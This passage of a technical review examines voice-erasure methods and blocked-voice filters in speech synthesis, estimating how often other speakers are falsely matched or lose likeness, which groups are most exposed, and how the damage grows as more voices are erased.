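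The entries on the list aren't independent either. If two listed people sound alike, they will match many of the same outsiders, so adding the second harms fewer new people than the formula implies. Adding someone whose voice is unlike any already on the list exposes a new group of people who sound similar to that person.

Sholokhov and colleagues also calculated how often a verifier would confuse a speaker with the person who sounds most like them. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen speakers, they looked for the most similar person among a varying number of others of the same sex. With 1,000 people to search, the rate of confusion was between 12% and 28% at the strictest of three thresholds, depending on the verifier and the speakers' sex. For a filter, this is the chance that a service with 1,000 users of the erased speaker's sex would mistake the most similar-sounding user for the erased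 speaker.

For larger populations, the researchers generated artificial scores from a statistical model. For 100,000 men, with one of their verifiers and the same strict threshold, the model gave a rate of 70%, which they considered too high. After they adjusted it by hand to fit the real data for smaller groups, it gave 54%. Both of their verifiers are much weaker than ResNet-124, so the exact rates are out of date. But any verifier will confuse some pairs of speakers if the population is large enough, and large services are more likely to have such pairs among their users.

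### Blocked-voice lists at commercial services

Some companies already use such lists, mostly to protect public figures rather than private individuals who ask for removal. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, blocks what it calls "no-go voices". Its page *What are No-Go Voices?* says the safeguard restricts clones that "approximate the voices of prominent public figures". Another copy of the page covers only political figures, including those in US and UK elections, so the company seems to have changed its stated policy at some point. *An update on our preparation for elections* says the list includes "hundreds" of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities, and that ElevenLabs has kept expanding the safeguard. The company's safety page also mentions blocking "other high risk voices", which could include almost anyone.

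OpenAI called for a similar measure in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which previewed Voice Engine, a model that clones a voice from 15 seconds of audio. The company wrote that any broad release of such technology should come with a list that prevents the creation of voices "too similar to prominent figures".

Both companies define a match by how the voice sounds, regardless of whose it is. If a man who naturally sounds like a senator cloned his own voice, the clone would approximate a prominent figure's. Read literally, the rule covers him, so a filter that blocked him would be working correctly. ElevenLabs' explanation of the policy has no exception for people like him, and it gives no threshold, false match rate or appeal procedure.

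In the *VoxWatch* results, ResNet-124 has a rate of one false match in 32,000 comparisons. As a rough guess, a filter with 300 names on its list would wrongly match about 0.9% of other people at that rate. ElevenLabs's figure could be much lower, because it may use a better verifier or a stricter threshold, and users can upload longer recordings than the benchmark's five-second clips. A company could measure its own figure by running its filter on recordings of people who have proved who they are.

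The closest thing to a published error rate is for a filter that permits listed voices instead of blocking them. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, a model that can talk with users directly, would speak only in preset voices recorded by professional actors. A classifier checks the speech as the model produces it and stops the conversation if the voice departs from the chosen preset. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the classifier caught every meaningful departure in the company's internal tests. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnects some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

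A precision of 0.96 means that four in 100 alarms were false, but the false alarm rate can't be calculated without knowing how many normal conversations the test contained. If there were as many normal conversations as real departures, about 4.2% of the normal ones set off an alarm. If there were ten times as many, about 0.42% did. The task is easier than checking a list of erased speakers because the classifier only has to compare the output with one known voice. An approved list avoids mistaking people for erased speakers they sound like, but only by preventing all users from cloning voices.

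Some companies let users appeal the results of related checks. ElevenLabs requires users to verify their own voice for a "professional" voice clone. According to its *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?*, people who use up their attempts can try again after 24 hours or ask the support team to look into it. That procedure is for recordings that don't sound enough like the user, whereas people who sound like an erased speaker have recordings that sound too much like someone else. D-ID, which animates photographs of faces, has a procedure for the corresponding mistake with images. Its *Why was my image blocked by moderation* tells users to contact support if the system has wrongly flagged a picture as showing a famous person. Customers on more expensive plans can also request a manual review by the legal team, after a short verification process.

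## Which speakers are most exposed?

Nobody has measured how the harm from erasing a voice varies between groups of people. None of the four studies of voice erasure in speech synthesis breaks down its main results by sex, accent or age. Lee and colleagues treated five women and five men who read for LibriSpeech as opted out, but they report one average for all ten. They used only the English part of a multilingual corpus, and the other three studies used English audiobooks. The 25 people who rated voices for Kim and colleagues were aged 20 to 45 and had to be highly proficient in English.

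The results also provide little evidence about recording conditions. In the closest test, Kim and colleagues took LibriSpeech clips of four to ten seconds, covered half of each with noise ten times as powerful as the speech, and had VoiceBox regenerate the covered half. Speaker similarity (SIM) was 0.666 for the original model and 0.641 after teacher-guided unlearning (TGU). This drop of 0.025 is slightly larger than the 0.018 drop after TGU in ordinary voice cloning. But the model could still use the clean half of each clip, so the test doesn't show what happens to someone whose whole voice prompt is noisy.

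Any answer therefore has to start from indirect evidence, mainly about which voices a model places close together.

### What a speaker embedding contains

Researchers can test what an embedding contains besides the speaker's identity. They compute embeddings for many labeled recordings and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict one property, such as the speaker's sex, from the embedding alone. If the probe does well on new recordings, the embedding must contain that information.

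*Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (2019) used probes for sex, speaking rate, the words spoken, the recording session, and the type of noise or music added to the recording. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) tested whether a probe could identify which of six channels a recording came from. A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. The 2019 study had 49 men and 13 women, so a classifier that always answered "man" would have been correct for 79% of the speakers. With six equally common channels, guessing would be correct 17% of the time.

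According to the review of earlier work in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), sex is the easiest of three demographic properties to predict from speaker embeddings, followed by accent and then age. A linear classifier is enough for sex, while accent and age often require a more complex one. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) could also identify words with high accuracy from every embedding it tested, so the embeddings of two people who read the same script might be a little more alike than their voices are.

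A probe can't show how much a property affects SIM, though. Suppose that sex adds a component of length $a$ to every embedding, in one direction $u$ for women and in the opposite direction for men:

$$e_i = s_i\,a\,u + r_i,\qquad s_i=\pm1$$

The rest of the embedding, $r_i$, is perpendicular to $u$, and the whole vector has length 1. The SIM of two people is then

$$e_1^{\top}e_2 = s_1s_2\,a^2 + r_1^{\top}r_2$$

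Other things being equal, two people of the same sex score $2a^2$ higher than a woman and a man. For $a=0.1$ the difference is 0.02, which would be too small to notice amid the ordinary variation between strangers, though a probe could identify everyone's sex without error. For $a=0.3$ the difference is 0.18, and the closest matches to a woman whose voice was erased would mostly be women.

This kind of grouping makes overall error rates understate the rates for the people at risk. If a recognizer confused only people of the same sex, and half of its users were women, the false match rate among same-sex pairs would be twice the overall rate. If all false matches fell within ten equal-sized groups defined by sex and accent, the rate within groups would be ten times the overall rate. Whether women or men are more exposed depends on who is erased and on how similar the voices in each group are,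 because erasing a voice mainly puts others of the same sex at risk.

### Strangers who share a microphone

Rooms, microphones and phone lines also affect an embedding. By the same algebra, if a recording channel adds its own component of length $c$, two recordings made through that channel score $c^2$ higher than they otherwise would. Random pairs of LibriSpeech readers have an average SIM of 0.09. A shared channel with $c=0.2$ would raise that average only to 0.13, but one with $c=0.5$ would raise it to 0.34, above the 0.32 that Kim and colleagues (2026) treat as the upper end of the normal range for different people.

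The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* found that classifiers identified the scene of a recording with less than 40% accuracy for every embedding, and concluded that the embeddings contain little information about scene. This is somewhat reassuring, but with ten equally common scenes, for example, 40% would be four times the accuracy of guessing. Scene is also a coarse category. Colleagues in a call center may use the same headset model, phone system and script, and patients who record their voices at one clinic may share a room and a microphone.

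Training could make a shared channel matter more. If all of an erased speaker's recordings come from one microphone at home, a model can distinguish them from other people's recordings partly by the sound of that microphone. The loss doesn't penalize this shortcut unless retained speakers in the training data have similar equipment. The shortcut is plausible because VoiceBox has no separate module for speaker identity. Nobody has looked for it, but a tester could play retained speakers' recordings through the erased speaker's microphone setup and check whether the imitations get worse.

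Research on speech recognition shows that erasure can also harm people who appear in the same recording as an erased person. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tries to stop a system from transcribing what opted-out people say in meetings. On two collections of meetings, the method reduced leakage of opted-out speakers' rarer words by 25.4% and 42.7%, while errors in transcribing retained speakers rose by only 1.2% and 2.3%. Those added errors appeared mainly in passages where both opted-out and retained people spoke, because the model had to suppress one voice while transcribing the other. Error rates hardly changed in passages with only retained speakers. A synthesizer could have a similar problem if an erased person can be heard in the background of a voice prompt, such as one taken from a family video or a panel discussion.

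People whose recordings differ from a typical audiobook may get a poor likeness even without an erasure. Unmodified F5-TTS reached an average SIM of 0.668 for ten LibriSpeech readers but only 0.217 for ten speakers from CREMA-D, a collection of short sentences acted with different emotions. TruS, Lee and colleagues' steering method, lowered the actors' score by 0.086, to 0.131. The readers' score fell more, by 0.180, but it started much higher. The emotional acting may partly explain the actors' low starting score. A test that measures only the fall in SIM could make people seem barely affected when the system never imitated them well.

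### False matches by group

Speaker verification offers more direct evidence, because researchers in that field sometimes compare error rates between groups. Their summary scores can hide the error that matters for spillover. *Fair-Gate* (2026), which aims to reduce differences between the sexes in voice verification, uses an index called GARBE. The index combines inequality in false matches with inequality in false non-matches, where the system fails to recognize the same person:

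$$\mathrm{GARBE}=\alpha\,G_{FMR}+(1-\alpha)\,G_{FNMR}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of the two errors, and $G$ is a Gini coefficient adjusted for the number of groups. For two groups with error rates $a$ and $b$, $G$ equals $|a-b|/(a+b)$.

Suppose the false match rate is 1.5% for women and 0.5% for men, the false non-match rates are equal, and $\alpha=0.5$. Then $G_{FMR}$ is 0.5 and GARBE is 0.25. GARBE would be the same if the two false match rates were swapped, so it doesn't show which sex is more exposed. It also combines both kinds of error, which suits a bank because both affect its customers, but retained speakers are at risk only from false matches. To estimate their exposure, an operator needs the false match rate for each group.

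Accent can change that rate even if the recognizer is good at telling people apart. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, cites a study by Mariel Estevez and Luciana Ferrer that compared verification systems across accents and sexes on celebrity interviews. The systems separated speakers about equally well across accents. But the scores were badly calibrated for some accents that were rare in the training data, meaning the same score indicated a different probability of a match than it did for other accents.

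The LibriSpeech scores for pairs of different speakers show roughly how much calibration can matter. If they follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.11, and about 0.26% of pairs would score above 0.40. Suppose all scores in one accent group are 0.10 higher, whether the two recordings come from the same person or different people. With a threshold of 0.50 for this group, a recognizer could tell its members apart as well as it does everyone else. But with a common threshold of 0.40, 2.9% of different-speaker pairs in the group would match, about 11 times the rate for everyone else. Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but a small shift can multiply the false match rate.

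A group's scarcity in the training data could produce such a shift. A recognizer learns to separate the speakers it trains on, and a small group supplies very few pairs of speakers. If 1% of 7,000 training speakers have a certain accent, those 70 people form 2,415 of the roughly 24.5 million pairs, or about 0.01%. Training therefore rewards the network for distinguishing people with this accent from everyone else, but does little to reward it for distinguishing them from each other. As a result, their embeddings may end up close together.

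Estevez and Ferrer's results support only part of this account. Separation held up reasonably well, but it would have suffered too if the members of rare accent groups had been packed so tightly that the systems couldn't tell them apart. The scores fit a milder version, in which a rare accent raises the scores of everyone who has it without erasing the differences between them. They also found that balancing the training data reduced the miscalibration, which suggests that scarcity was at least part of the cause.

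A synthesizer might also have more trouble with voices unlike those in its training data. Lertpetchpun and colleagues ran some of their StyleTTS2 experiments on 73 readers who were absent from the system's original training data. As erased speakers, these people were easier to suppress. With one person erased by teacher-guided poisoning, that person's SIM fell from 0.85 to 0.64, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.77 for someone in the training data. It would be natural to expect that unfamiliar voices are also easier to damage by accident. But retained speakers from outside the training data did about as well as those from inside it:

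| Method | Number erased | Loss of SIM, retained speakers in the training data | Loss of SIM, retained speakers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Teacher-guided | 15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

These differences are small and don't all point the same way. They count against the idea that a voice is fragile just because it wasn't in the training data. However, like the speakers in the training data, the 73 readers were reading English books aloud, and the method used some of their recordings during the erasure. A child or a speaker of Nigerian English may differ from the training voices in ways that these readers didn't.

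Children, older adults and people with speech disorders may be more exposed, mainly because their voices are scarce in training data. Older adults may be at less risk than the others, because embeddings encode age relatively weakly, so older voices are less likely to form a tight cluster. That finding is weak evidence about children, whose voices differ far more from a typical adult's. Slurred or hoarse speech might affect embeddings as strongly as an accent does, and so group together people who have the same disorder but don't otherwise sound alike. This hasn't been tested in speech synthesis.

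### Who asks to be erased

A person's exposure also depends on how many of the erased speakers belong to their own group. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes that unlearning experiments usually choose the people or examples to erase at random. Real requests won't be random. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) suggests that people from populations that models are biased against may be more likely to want their data erased. A list of politicians will be different again, and in many countries it will be mostly men.

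The table shows how the make-up of the list interacts with the false match rate. It assumes that an operator's filter holds 100 names, a tenth of users belong to a minority, false matches occur only within groups, and errors are independent. The false match rate within the majority is 0.1% per comparison.

| Minority names on the list | False match rate within the minority | Chance of a match, minority user | Chance of a match, majority user |
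|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 28.2% | 6.8% |

Minority users are much less exposed in the first row, where both groups have the same false match rate and request erasure equally often, because there are fewer erased people they could resemble. A false match rate 11 times as high, as in the accent example, roughly cancels this advantage. Minority users fare much worse only in the last row, where they also file three times their share of the requests. These percentages don't apply to unlearning, which has no explicit matching step, but the number of erased speakers who sound like a person should still matter.

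To tell which row applies, an operator needs to know the false match rate within each group and the make-up of its own list, not just the size of each group. It may not know the make-up of its list, since people who ask for erasure have no obvious reason to state their accent or their family's origin.

### Erasing groups from other kinds of model

Experiments outside speech synthesis give no simple answer to whether minorities lose more when some of their members are erased. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) tested models trained on three tabular datasets: records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), census data on income (Adult) and a survey of high-school students (HSLS). It deleted up to 20% of the training examples, choosing them from minority groups, from majority groups or at random from the whole dataset. The table shows overall accuracy after 20% were deleted with the paper's own unlearning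 method, which is designed to keep the results fair.

| Dataset | Before deletion | Random deletion | From minority groups | From majority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Adult | 81.6% | 81.9% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| HSLS | 72.4% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 72.5% |

Overall accuracy was about the same whichever group lost examples, but it changes little when accuracy drops only for a small group. If a minority makes up a tenth of the people and accuracy for them drops by ten percentage points, overall accuracy drops by only one point.

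An experiment on accents has the same limitation. *Quantum-Inspired Audio Unlearning* (2025) trained a network to recognize ten accents in English speech and then tried to make it forget the Spanish one. Gradient ascent and a related method removed the accent but reduced accuracy on the other nine to 8.33% or less, which is worse than guessing. A third method, Fisher forgetting, kept accuracy on the other nine at 96.37%, but the network still recognized every Spanish-accented recording. These figures are averages over nine accents, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy fell most for the accents closest to Spanish.

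*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each group. The researchers had CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, sort photographs of celebrities into young women, young men, old women and old men. Then they made it forget the category "young woman" in several ways. The table shows the share of photographs that one version of CLIP labeled correctly. Some values are calculated from the paper's averages and differences.

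| Group | Original | Prompt erasure | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women (erased) | 98.8% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Young men | 92.4% | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Old women | 25.8% | 97.0% | 25.9% |
| Old men | 45.4% | 45.4% | 11.0% |

Prompt erasure deletes the description "a photo of a young woman", so the model can no longer give that answer. After the deletion, accuracy for old women rose by 71 points, while the results for men hardly changed. CLIP represents young and old women as more alike (a cosine of 0.945) than young women and young men (0.885), and Haruna and colleagues see the result as bias moving to the nearest group. Old women benefited from the change because the original model had mislabeled about three quarters of their photographs, apparently often as young women, and it could no longer make that mistake. Young women were now mostly labeled as old.

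The refusal vector works more like deleting a direction in the earlier geometric example. Haruna and colleagues computed the direction from the average retained photograph to the average photograph of a young woman and removed it from every image. This time the men lost about 30 percentage points and the old women lost nothing, although old women were the group most similar to the erased one. The two other versions of CLIP showed the same pattern: men lost 28 to 41 points, and old women made small to moderate gains.

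The make-up of the retained group may explain this. About 80% of the retained photographs showed men, so the direction from their average to young women probably separated women from men more than young from old. Removing it would have taken away much of what identified the men as men. If so, people are most at risk when identifying them depends on the features the method removes, even if others resemble the erased group more.

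TruS could have a similar problem, because its steering direction also starts from an average of retained speakers. If most of the 30 speakers in that average were American men, the direction for a woman with an Indian accent would reflect a good deal of her sex and accent as well as what is unique to her. A woman matched by mistake could then lose more of her voice's distinctive qualities than an American man matched by mistake. Lee and colleagues didn't compare averages with different proportions of women or accents.

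### Who the test speakers are

Most of the results for retained speakers on VoiceBox and F5-TTS come from test-clean, a part of LibriSpeech. It contains recordings of 40 volunteers, 20 women and 20 men, reading English books aloud for free audiobooks, with about eight minutes of speech each. LibriSpeech's compilers ranked its readers by how accurately an existing speech recognizer transcribed them, called the better half "clean", and drew these 40 at random from that half.

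This choice probably excluded many of the people who seem most exposed from the indirect evidence. A reader with a strong regional accent, a speech disorder or a poor microphone is more likely to be transcribed badly and end up in the other half. The corpus lists each reader's sex but not their age or accent, so researchers can't tell how many older or foreign-accented readers remain. Results on test-clean don't show what would happen with languages other than English, phone calls or casual conversation, and they provide almost no evidence about children or people with speech disorders.

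The StyleTTS2 experiments have many more retained speakers, but those speakers come from the same audiobook project, and most belong to the "clean" half. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also used a restored version of the recordings, with much of the noise removed by software, so the corpus is less useful for finding out whether a shared room or microphone puts people at risk.

Comparing women with men would need no new recordings. If the change in SIM varied between readers with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between the averages for 20 women and 20 men would have a standard error of about 0.01, so the existing outputs could be used to detect a difference of 0.02 or 0.03. Comparing accents or ages would require a different set of speakers.

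### When the synthetic voice is the only one

So far, exposure has meant the chance of being affected, but the harm to those affected varies at least as much. Someone who clones their own voice to narrate a holiday video can record the narration instead, while a person who can no longer speak may have no other way to be heard in their own voice.

OpenAI reported in its 2024 preview of Voice Engine that doctors had used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumor. The voice prompt came from a video she had recorded for a school project. If a speaker filter blocked someone in her position, she couldn't record a new clip, and she might have few old ones to choose from. She would also fail identity checks that require reading a sentence aloud.

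Damage short of a block would add up over a day of conversation. TruS added about 1.2 percentage points to the word error rate for LibriSpeech readers. If listeners misheard as often as the recognizer did, someone who speaks 5,000 words a day through a synthesizer would be misheard on about 60 more of them. Family and friends would also hear a voice less like the speaker's own in every conversation.

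Illness may increase both the chance of being affected and the resulting harm. People who record their voices only after their speech has begun to slur might sound like others with the same condition, and using the same clinic microphone and script could make their recordings more alike. People who made good recordings while healthy avoid the resemblance caused by slurring. No one has measured either effect, but an operator could look for both by running its filter on clinic recordings of slurred speech.

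People who rely on a synthetic copy of their own voice have almost no effect on averages over all users. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of whom rely on such a copy, and its filter wrongly matches 0.9% of users, the rough estimate given earlier for a list of 300 names. The filter would match about 9,000 people by mistake, and about nine of them would lose the voice they speak with.

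## How much do other voices lose as removal becomes more thorough?

A company can erase a voice more thoroughly by pushing the synthesizer's output further from that voice, and it can also erase more people's voices. Researchers have tried both on three synthesizers, with between one and 100 erased speakers. Nearly all the results for other people are averages over retained speakers in general, so they measure the damage to a typical voice. Someone who sounds like an erased speaker may do worse, as happened with sample-guided unlearning (SGU) on VoiceBox.

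One way to weigh suppression against damage is to divide the average loss in speaker similarity (SIM) among retained speakers by the drop among erased ones:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\text{retained SIM before}-\text{retained SIM after}}{\text{erased SIM before}-\text{erased SIM after}}$$

A ratio of 0 means retained speakers lost nothing on average, while a ratio of 1 means everyone lost equally, as would happen if the system got worse at imitating people in general. The table gives ratios calculated from published averages for SGU and teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), each with ten erased speakers.

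| Synthesizer | Method | Erased SIM, before and after | Retained SIM, before and after | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox | SGU | 0.708, 0.194 | 0.649, 0.523 | 0.25 |
| VoiceBox | TGU | 0.708, 0.169 | 0.649, 0.631 | 0.03 |
| F5-TTS | SGU | 0.657, 0.106 | 0.678, 0.290 | 0.70 |
| F5-TTS | TGU | 0.657, 0.510 | 0.678, 0.549 | 0.88 |

### Near-complete suppression on VoiceBox

A reasonable goal for erasure is output that resembles the erased speaker no more than a stranger does. In the LibriSpeech recordings that Kim and colleagues measured, the middle half of different-speaker pairs scored between 0.02 and 0.17. TGU's 0.169 is at the top of that range, and SGU's 0.194 is just above it. The two methods suppressed the erased voices about equally well, but SGU lowered retained speakers' SIM seven times as much as TGU did.

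The 25 people in the listening test also heard a clear change. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the output's similarity to erased speakers' prompts at 4.44 for the original model, 1.45 for SGU and 1.28 for TGU. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated sound quality for erased speakers 0.53 points worse with SGU than with the original model, and 0.45 points worse with TGU. For retained speakers, the differences were 0.15 and 0.02 points, both smaller than the reported margins of error. The words stayed clear, with a word error rate (WER) of 2.5% or less for erased speakers under both methods.

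Better suppression doesn't always come at other people's expense. When VoiceBox generates speech, it can run its network once with the voice prompt and text and once without them, then exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat v=(1+\alpha)\,v(w,y,x_{ctx})-\alpha\,v(w)$$

With the TGU model, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.7 lowered the erased speakers' SIM from 0.265 to 0.169 and raised the retained speakers' SIM from 0.552 to 0.631. At $\alpha=1$, both scores were slightly worse than at 0.7. Kim and colleagues don't report SIM for the original model at the other settings, so it isn't clear how much of the low 0.552 is due to the erasure. Comparing two erasure methods requires using the same $\alpha$ for both.

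Kim and colleagues also varied the number of people they erased at once:

| Erased speakers | Retained SIM, SGU | Erased SIM, SGU | Retained SIM, TGU | Erased SIM, TGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.173 | 0.624 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.566 | 0.209 | 0.626 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 0.194 | 0.631 | 0.169 |

Under SGU, the average loss for retained speakers doubled from 0.063 to 0.126 as the number of erased speakers rose from one to ten. These averages are compatible with general damage that grows with every erasure, but also with an effect of resemblance, because a longer list of erased speakers leaves fewer people who sound unlike everyone on it.

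TGU seems to have harmed other voices slightly less as it erased more speakers, which would be surprising. The likely reason is the length of training. The paper gives 10,000 training steps for this comparison, but the scores for ten speakers are identical to those from the main experiment, which ran for 145,000. If the models for one and three speakers had only 10,000 steps, the ten-speaker model's longer training may have repaired the damage caused by erasing more speakers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that TGU can erase more people without further harm to other voices.

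Whether the erased speaker's recordings were in the original training data made little difference. When Kim and colleagues erased one person whose recordings were not in that data, that speaker's SIM fell from 0.678 to 0.157 under SGU and 0.186 under TGU. Retained speakers averaged 0.602 under SGU and 0.630 under TGU, slightly better than when the one erased speaker came from the training data. This result contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that SGU and TGU "cannot handle unseen individuals", at least for one person.

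The erasure was also hard to undo with a small amount of audio. Kim and colleagues trained the TGU model on one minute of speech from each of the ten erased speakers, as an attacker trying to restore their voices might. The erased speakers' SIM stayed at 0.162 while everyone else's fell to 0.226, so an attacker with so little audio would mostly make the model worse at imitating everyone else.

TGU did have a small drawback that SIM doesn't capture. For speech generated without a voice prompt, Fréchet Speech Distance rose from 170.2 to 177.8. The distance between two halves of the real recordings was 164.4, so the excess over that baseline more than doubled, from 5.8 to 13.4. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to a loss of diversity. The score doesn't measure which kinds of voice became rarer, so voices like those of the erased speakers may or may not be among them.

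### The same methods on F5-TTS

TGU did little harm to retained speakers' voices on VoiceBox, but that result did not hold when Lee and colleagues reimplemented TGU and SGU on F5-TTS using Kim and colleagues' released code. There, TGU lowered the retained speakers' SIM almost as much as the erased speakers', by 0.129 compared with 0.147. SGU suppressed the erased voices far more, but it also lowered the retained speakers' SIM by more than half.

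Extra training explains only a small part of these losses. When Lee and colleagues trained F5-TTS further on retained speakers alone, retained SIM fell by 0.024. Too little training probably doesn't explain TGU's weak suppression, because TGU took 430 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 48 hours for SGU.

The settings for SGU and TGU may have been a poor fit for F5-TTS, though. Lee and colleagues were comparing these methods with TruS, their own steering method, and they don't describe tuning either one for this model. TGU also uses speech that the original model generates without a voice prompt as its training targets, so that speech needs to be clear and in varied voices. They don't report how well F5-TTS produces such speech. Poor targets could have both weakened the erasure and harmed other voices.

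Even so, TGU's advantage on VoiceBox did not carry over to F5-TTS. On VoiceBox, TGU suppressed the ten erased voices about as well as SGU did, and retained speakers lost far less. On F5-TTS, TGU's suppression was much weaker than SGU's and its loss ratio was higher. An operator can't assume that a method that spares retained speakers on one synthesizer will spare them on another. The finding that TGU spared similar speakers also comes from VoiceBox, so it may not hold on other synthesizers either.

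### Why the SIM scores don't line up

SIM scores aren't directly comparable across the papers on the three synthesizers because each uses a different embedding model. Kim and colleagues use WavLM-TDCNN for VoiceBox, Lee and colleagues use ECAPA-TDNN for F5-TTS, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues use a different version of WavLM for StyleTTS2. In the VoiceBox paper, two real recordings of the same person score 0.66 on average. In the StyleTTS2 paper, the output scores nearly as high, 0.63, against a person's original prompt even after a filter has replaced that prompt with someone else's.

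*Monotonicity-Guided Semantic Alignment for Zero-shot Multispeaker Image-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a higher average, 0.946, for pairs of real recordings by the same speaker. It uses a WavLM verifier and recordings from LibriTTS-R, the restored audiobook corpus that Lertpetchpun and colleagues also used. Part of the difference from 0.66 may come from the cleaner audio.

The choice of embedding model can change which of two groups a synthesizer appears to imitate better. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) tested zero-shot systems on queer and transgender voices and on a comparison group. For one system, ZONOS, SIM was significantly higher for queer and transgender voices when measured with ECAPA-TDNN, significantly lower with TitaNet-L, and not significantly different with ReDimNet-M. A tester who finds that an erasure harmed one group more than another should therefore confirm the result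 with a second embedding model.

The loss ratio avoids part of the problem because stretching or shifting the whole SIM scale changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels out. The ratio can still be affected if one embedding model compresses high scores more than low ones, or responds to different features of the voice. The choice of embedding model probably can't explain a difference as large as the one between 0.03 and 0.88 for TGU, but it might explain a difference between 0.70 and 0.88.

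### From one erased speaker to 100 on StyleTTS2

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested the longest lists of speakers to erase, removing 1, 15 and 100 people from StyleTTS2. The table covers speakers from the training data. Before any erasure, SIM was 0.87 for retained speakers and 0.88 for erased ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen score for a retained speaker is higher than one for an erased speaker.

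| Method | Erased speakers | Retained SIM | Erased SIM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided | 1 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Teacher-guided | 15 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Teacher-guided | 100 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Encoder-guided | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Encoder-guided | 15 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Encoder-guided | 100 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
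| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 15 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

When the encoder-guided method erased up to 15 speakers, retained speakers lost nothing on average, although the method only partly suppressed the erased voices. When it erased 100, retained speakers lost 0.04 and erased speakers lost only 0.07, a loss ratio of about 0.6. The ratio for the teacher-guided method was about 0.8. Erasing 100 speakers therefore did little for the people who had asked for it, and retained speakers lost more than half as much as they did.

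Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding. With 100 erased speakers, the regions around their voices overlap, so pushing the output away from one erased voice may push it towards another. But erasing many speakers doesn't have to harm retained ones. With the same 100 erased speakers, the ideal filter, which is given the speaker's identity, kept retained speakers' SIM at 0.87 and reached an AUC of 0.91. The difficulty is training the network to tell so many people apart.

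Longer training might have improved the results for 100 erased speakers, but the paper doesn't test this. Every model had 60,000 training steps, and about half of the examples used an erased speaker's prompt. A single erased speaker therefore supplied about 50% of the prompts, while each of 100 supplied about 0.5%. The single-speaker results are also uncertain, because they depend heavily on who that speaker was.

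The triplet loss, which penalizes output that stays close to an erased voice, made the biggest difference when one speaker was erased. It lowered that speaker's SIM to 0.48, compared with 0.63 when another person's prompt is used, so the output resembled the erased speaker less than a randomly chosen real voice does. This low similarity and the loss of clarity and naturalness both fit the conjecture that the triplet loss pushes the output out of the range of natural voices.

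The benefit of the triplet loss mostly disappeared with 15 erased speakers, where the AUC was 0.76 with it and 0.77 without it. With 100 erased speakers, it raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.64, but it now also harmed retained speakers. Their SIM fell from 0.83 to 0.78, their WER rose from 2.97% to 3.67%, and their naturalness score fell from 4.27 to 4.14 out of 5. The penalty applied only to prompts from erased speakers during training, so the harm must have spread through the shared weights or through confusion between speakers.

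### Keeping a distance from every erased voice

An erased speaker's prompt should no longer produce that speaker's voice, but the replacement could happen to sound like someone else who also opted out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measure this risk with Max-FSSIM, which compares each output with the nearest of the other erased speakers:

$$\text{Max-FSSIM}=\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{s\in F,\;s\neq i}\cos\big(\phi(u),\bar e_s\big)\Big]$$

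Here $u$ is speech generated from a prompt by erased speaker $i$, and $\phi(u)$ is its embedding. $F$ is the set of erased speakers, and $\bar e_s$ is the average embedding of speaker $s$. A companion score, Avg-FSSIM, averages over the other erased speakers instead of taking the maximum.

When the erased set was 15 speakers from the training data, Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for every system, including the unaltered model. With 100 speakers, it was 0.94 for the unaltered model and between 0.91 and 0.95 for the trained ones. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that "worst-case identity leakage" remains unresolved. Avg-FSSIM was lower, between 0.67 and 0.74, so the output usually closely resembled only some of the erased speakers.

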